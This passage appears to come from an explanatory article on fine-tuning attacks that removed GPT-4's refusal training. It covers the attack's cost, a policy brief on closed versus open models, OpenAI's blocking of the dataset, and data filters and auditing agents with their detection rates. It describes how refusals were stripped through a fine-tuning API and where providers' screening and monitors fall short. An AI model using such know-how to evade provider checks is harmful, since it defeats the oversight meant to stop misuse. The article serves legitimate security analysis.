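One pass over 87,743 tokens at $0.24 per thousand costs $21.06, and three passes cost $63.18. The $2.10 figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo is also consistent only with three passes. OpenAI used three passes in its pricing example, where training on a 100,000-token file cost $2.40.

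That example also reveals a misprint in the revised paper, which lists the price of fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo as $0.080 per thousand tokens, ten times the correct $0.0080. At the misprinted price, the GPT-3.5 job would have cost about $21. The preprint by Zhan and colleagues gives the correct price, and the totals in both versions are based on it.

Fine-tuning GPT-4 had no public price, so the team estimated one by assuming that it cost 30 times as much as fine-tuning GPT-3.5, the same ratio as for generating text. The estimate was too high. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning* later listed a price of $90 per million tokens for GPT-4, at which the training would cost $23.69. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) listed $25 per million for GPT-4o, at which the same training would cost $6.58.

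The largest item, $135, is also the most inflated, because the estimate treats the free AdvBench requests as paid work. Counting only the research assistants' one hour of work would reduce it to $17. With OpenAI's later price for GPT-4 training, the whole process would cost about $86. Even that total covers more data than the attack needed, since a tenth of the data worked well.

The estimate covers one successful run and leaves out other costs, including the extra runs for the data-size test, any failed attempts, the labour of testing the finished model, and the expertise needed to plan the work and recognise a useful answer. It also assumes that crowd workers could filter the training data at eight cents an answer, although one of the researchers did the filtering. For someone starting from nothing, the omitted costs could easily exceed the savings, but an experienced person would probably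 still have spent hundreds of dollars at most.

Money was therefore a minor obstacle compared with access, because ordinary customers could not buy GPT-4 fine-tuning in November 2023. It is no longer for sale either. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4 and its fine-tuned versions.

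## What did the result mean for the security of closed models?

The GPT-4 experiment showed that keeping a model's weights private doesn't stop customers from removing its refusals if the provider sells fine-tuning. But customers still have to run the fine-tuned model on the provider's computers, where the provider can monitor how they use it. Whether a closed model is much safer than an open-weight one therefore depends on how the provider uses its remaining control.

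### The case for treating closed models like open ones

In January 2024, Henderson, Qi and colleagues put the argument to policymakers in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. OpenAI had argued that models like GPT-3.5 were not high-risk if the provider excluded high-risk uses in its guidelines, periodically assessed the potential for misuse and took reasonable precautions. Henderson and colleagues objected that a fine-tuning API lets customers remove the precautions. By then OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered such customisation or had announced it.

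Policymakers had recently considered restricting the release of open models, including through export controls. If customers can remove the refusals from a closed model as cheaply as from an open one, a law aimed only at open releases misses part of the risk. The brief therefore advised policymakers to focus less on whether a model is open or closed and more on how people use it, on sharing information and on reducing risk.

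The brief's evidence came from experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 by Qi and colleagues, the same seven people who wrote the brief. The brief does not cite Zhan and colleagues' preprint, which had appeared two months earlier. This left a gap in the argument, because a retrained GPT-3.5 might have offered an attacker little more than existing uncensored models did. Zhan and colleagues showed that fine-tuning could remove GPT-4's refusal training too. Since GPT-4 was the most capable model of its time, their result extended the argument to abilities that nobody could get from an open-weight model.

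The brief is also inconsistent about how much risk fine-tuning APIs add. It says in one place that they bring the risks of closed models "closer" to those of open models, elsewhere that the risks are "similar", and near the end that they are "the same". The experiments support "closer", because they show that removing refusals was about as easy in a closed model as in an open one. They did not measure what happens afterward, when the owner of an open-weight model can work unobserved but the customer of a closed model must send every request to the provider.

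### What the provider still controls

Besides monitoring use and suspending accounts, a provider can inspect a customer's training file before using it, test the finished model before the customer gets access, and withdraw the model if it finds abuse. When researchers discover a new attack, the provider can change its checks for every customer at once. If the owner of a downloaded Llama 2 removes its refusals, Meta can only try to make its next model harder to alter.

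When OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-4o in August 2024, it said it continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them.

Henderson and colleagues accepted part of this reply. They thought that closed models might prove easier to protect in future, but in January 2024 they considered no existing safeguard foolproof and judged open and closed models to be on "a relatively even playing field". Their list of possible safeguards favours closed models more than this conclusion does. It includes screening customers' training data, filtering a model's outputs before users see them, and repeating the safety training after a customer has fine-tuned the model. A closed provider can run these safeguards itself, but an attacker who has downloaded a model's weights would skip them.

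The brief's other suggestions were to remove dangerous material from the pre-training data and to build models that resist harmful fine-tuning. A developer could do either before releasing weights, so closed models would have less of an advantage if the methods worked well enough.

The provider's control reduces customers' privacy, as Henderson and colleagues also pointed out. To check every training file, the provider has to inspect all its customers' training data, even if software does the inspecting. A hospital or a bank may want to fine-tune a model on the records it least wants to share. If the provider also monitors use, it sees what people ask the fine-tuned model. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids this exposure, but gives up the outside supervision that makes the closed model safer.

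### OpenAI's response to the attack

Zhan and colleagues used a file full of openly harmful requests and direct answers, which should have been among the easiest material for OpenAI's screening to recognise, yet it got through. However, the experiment took place before GPT-4 fine-tuning was generally available, so OpenAI may not yet have had its full screening in place.

Zhan and colleagues told OpenAI what they had found, and the company added safeguards. When the team tried the method again, OpenAI rejected certain harmful prompts, which made the attack harder. But the team reported that their own training examples still passed.

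In December 2023, Pelrine and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR AI, reported that OpenAI's moderation now blocked the same dataset. OpenAI also refused to train GPT-4 on two other openly harmful datasets that they submitted, one of 10 examples and one of 100, but accepted both for GPT-3.5. This suggests that the filter could recognise harmful examples in general, not just one reported file. Pelrine and colleagues added that GPT-4 fine-tuning remained vulnerable to other attacks.

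The revised paper of April 2024 still repeats the older sentence about the examples passing, most likely because nobody updated it. The revision includes new fine-tuning runs on parts of the same data, so the team may have kept some access that ordinary customers lacked, but they could equally have done those runs before the block. Anyone who reads only the revised version will think the examples were still passing, although another group had reported them blocked four months earlier.

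This episode is good evidence for the argument in defence of closed models. OpenAI learnt of the attack and had stopped its published form by the month after the preprint appeared, when few customers could fine-tune GPT-4. It could not have done this for a model whose weights it had released. But OpenAI was acting on a report from researchers who were working with it. An attacker would have had good reason to keep quiet, and the company would have had to detect the training file or the resulting model by itself.

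### Later checks on data and models

OpenAI later described a safety evaluation, run after fine-tuning, that doesn't depend on recognising the training file as harmful. According to its developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence, sexual content and advice on illicit acts. Each category has a pass threshold. If too many of the model's answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from use and tells the customer which categories it failed. The guide does not give the thresholds.

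The model that Zhan and colleagues produced would almost certainly have failed such a test, because it answered nearly every plainly worded harmful request.

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, checks both the training data and the fine-tuned model. According to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Microsoft scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and does not start training if it finds harmful content above a set severity. After training, an automated system holds simulated conversations with the new model and blocks it if it produces harmful content too often. Customers cannot change the thresholds. The list of harms is shorter than OpenAI's and has no separate category for illicit advice.

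Microsoft's design also partly addresses the privacy objection, though customers still have to let its software read all their training data. The checks run in a private workspace for each customer, in the same region as the customer's service, and Microsoft says it keeps only the final verdict, not the data.

Screening is less effective on data that isn't openly harmful. Qi and colleagues found that customers can weaken a model's refusals by accident, and an ordinary toxicity filter would not flag a file of everyday questions. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined what such training does inside the open-weight model Llama 3 8B. The fine-tuned model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but it had a stronger tendency to comply. This resembles the general "affirmativeness" that Zhan and colleagues proposed but did not test.

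Zhang and colleagues used the finding to build a filter. They gave the model harmful requests paired with either a compliant answer or a refusal, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with compliance:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h\left(x_i, y_i^{\text{accept}}\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h\left(x_i, y_i^{\text{refuse}}\right)$$

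Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ harmful requests, $y_i^{\text{accept}}$ and $y_i^{\text{refuse}}$ are answers that accept and refuse it, and $h$ is the model's average activation over an answer at one chosen layer. The filter scores each example in a customer's file by how far it would push the model in the direction $v$, then removes the highest-scoring ones. Zhang and colleagues report that training on low-scoring examples preserved the refusals of three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Only the provider of a closed model can run this filter on it, because nobody else can see the activations. It is unknown whether the filter would work as well on a much larger model.

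Even a better filter of this type would check each example separately. In *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) found that checking training examples or requests one at a time cannot reliably prevent misuse. They recommended research into defences that consider many examples or requests together.

### An automated auditor

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested a defence of this broader kind. They gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 access to a customer's training file and to the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent could read training examples, question both models, run a test of 330 harmful requests and adapt that test to anything suspicious in the file. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. A provider would block or investigate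 jobs that scored above some threshold.

The researchers used OpenAI's service to make eight adversarial models, each based on an attack from earlier research, and five benign ones. They chose attacks that basic data moderation does not catch. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of adversarial models and 100 of benign ones per set.

| Tools available to the agent | Detected with no false positives | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
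|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Reading the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, questions to both models, adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, with summaries of the whole file | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, with summaries and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The best detection rate was 56.2%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The standard test did poorly on its own, which suggests that safety evaluations run after training can miss adversarial models. Some of these models looked fairly safe until the agent used the training data to decide what to look for.

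The 56.2% detection rate is uncertain. It was measured at a 1% false-positive rate, which means one false alarm in only 100 benign audits. When Egler and colleagues allowed none, the same set of tools detected just 6.2%. Removing the ability to run code cut detection at the 1% rate from 56.2% to 4.2%. The 56.2% was also the best result from nine sets of tools, all tried on the same 13 models, so some of its lead may be luck. However, some false alarms were partly justified, because benign training had unintentionally weakened the models' refusals. At a 5% false-positive rate, the three largest sets of tools all detected between 57% and 61%, which is probably a better guide to what the agent could do.

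A false-positive rate of 1% can still be too high for a large service. If $d$ is the detection rate, $f$ the false-positive rate and $b$ the share of jobs that are adversarial, the chance that a flagged job really is adversarial is

$$\frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

If one job in a thousand is adversarial, then with $d = 0.562$ and $f = 0.01$, a flagged job has a 5.3% chance of being adversarial, so about 18 of every 19 flagged customers would have done nothing wrong. A provider could hardly ban customers on that basis. It would need people to review the flagged jobs and look at customers' data, which intrudes on privacy more than automated scanning does.

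Egler and colleagues deliberately tested attacks that are harder to spot than the one on GPT-4, which used an openly harmful training file and produced a model whose harmful behaviour was not concealed. Their results therefore don't show that an attack like the one on GPT-4 would have an even chance of success today. They suggest that a closed provider can stop crude attacks with fairly simple checks but can't yet promise to stop a skilled attacker who has studied those checks.

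### The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

OpenAI is now withdrawing its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will be unable to create new training jobs.

OpenAI has given commercial and technical reasons for shutting down self-serve fine-tuning. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which the company told developers that newer models follow instructions much better and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so fewer uses require fine-tuning. The quoted passages don't mention safety. The decision removes a route for attack, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI thought the route was impossible to defend.

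OpenAI took the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Zhan and colleagues had attacked, offline on 23 October 2026 as scheduled, according to *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) in the Brazilian magazine BIT. OpenAI said it was retiring this group of older models for reliability and to give developers a simpler choice. Any surviving copy of the uncensored Llama 2 that wrote the training answers still works, and nobody can withdraw it.

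OpenAI also plans to shut down the remaining fine-tuned models on 14 January 2027, along with their base models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" versions of both. A customer who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the last day before the January cut-off for training could use the result for little more than a week, though OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

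A provider's power to withdraw a model also depends on who else hosts it. In February 2026, before OpenAI announced the closure, Microsoft told existing customers that they could continue to train both models on its Foundry platform (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). In May 2026, according to Sawers, business customers could also still fine-tune other companies' closed models, such as Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.
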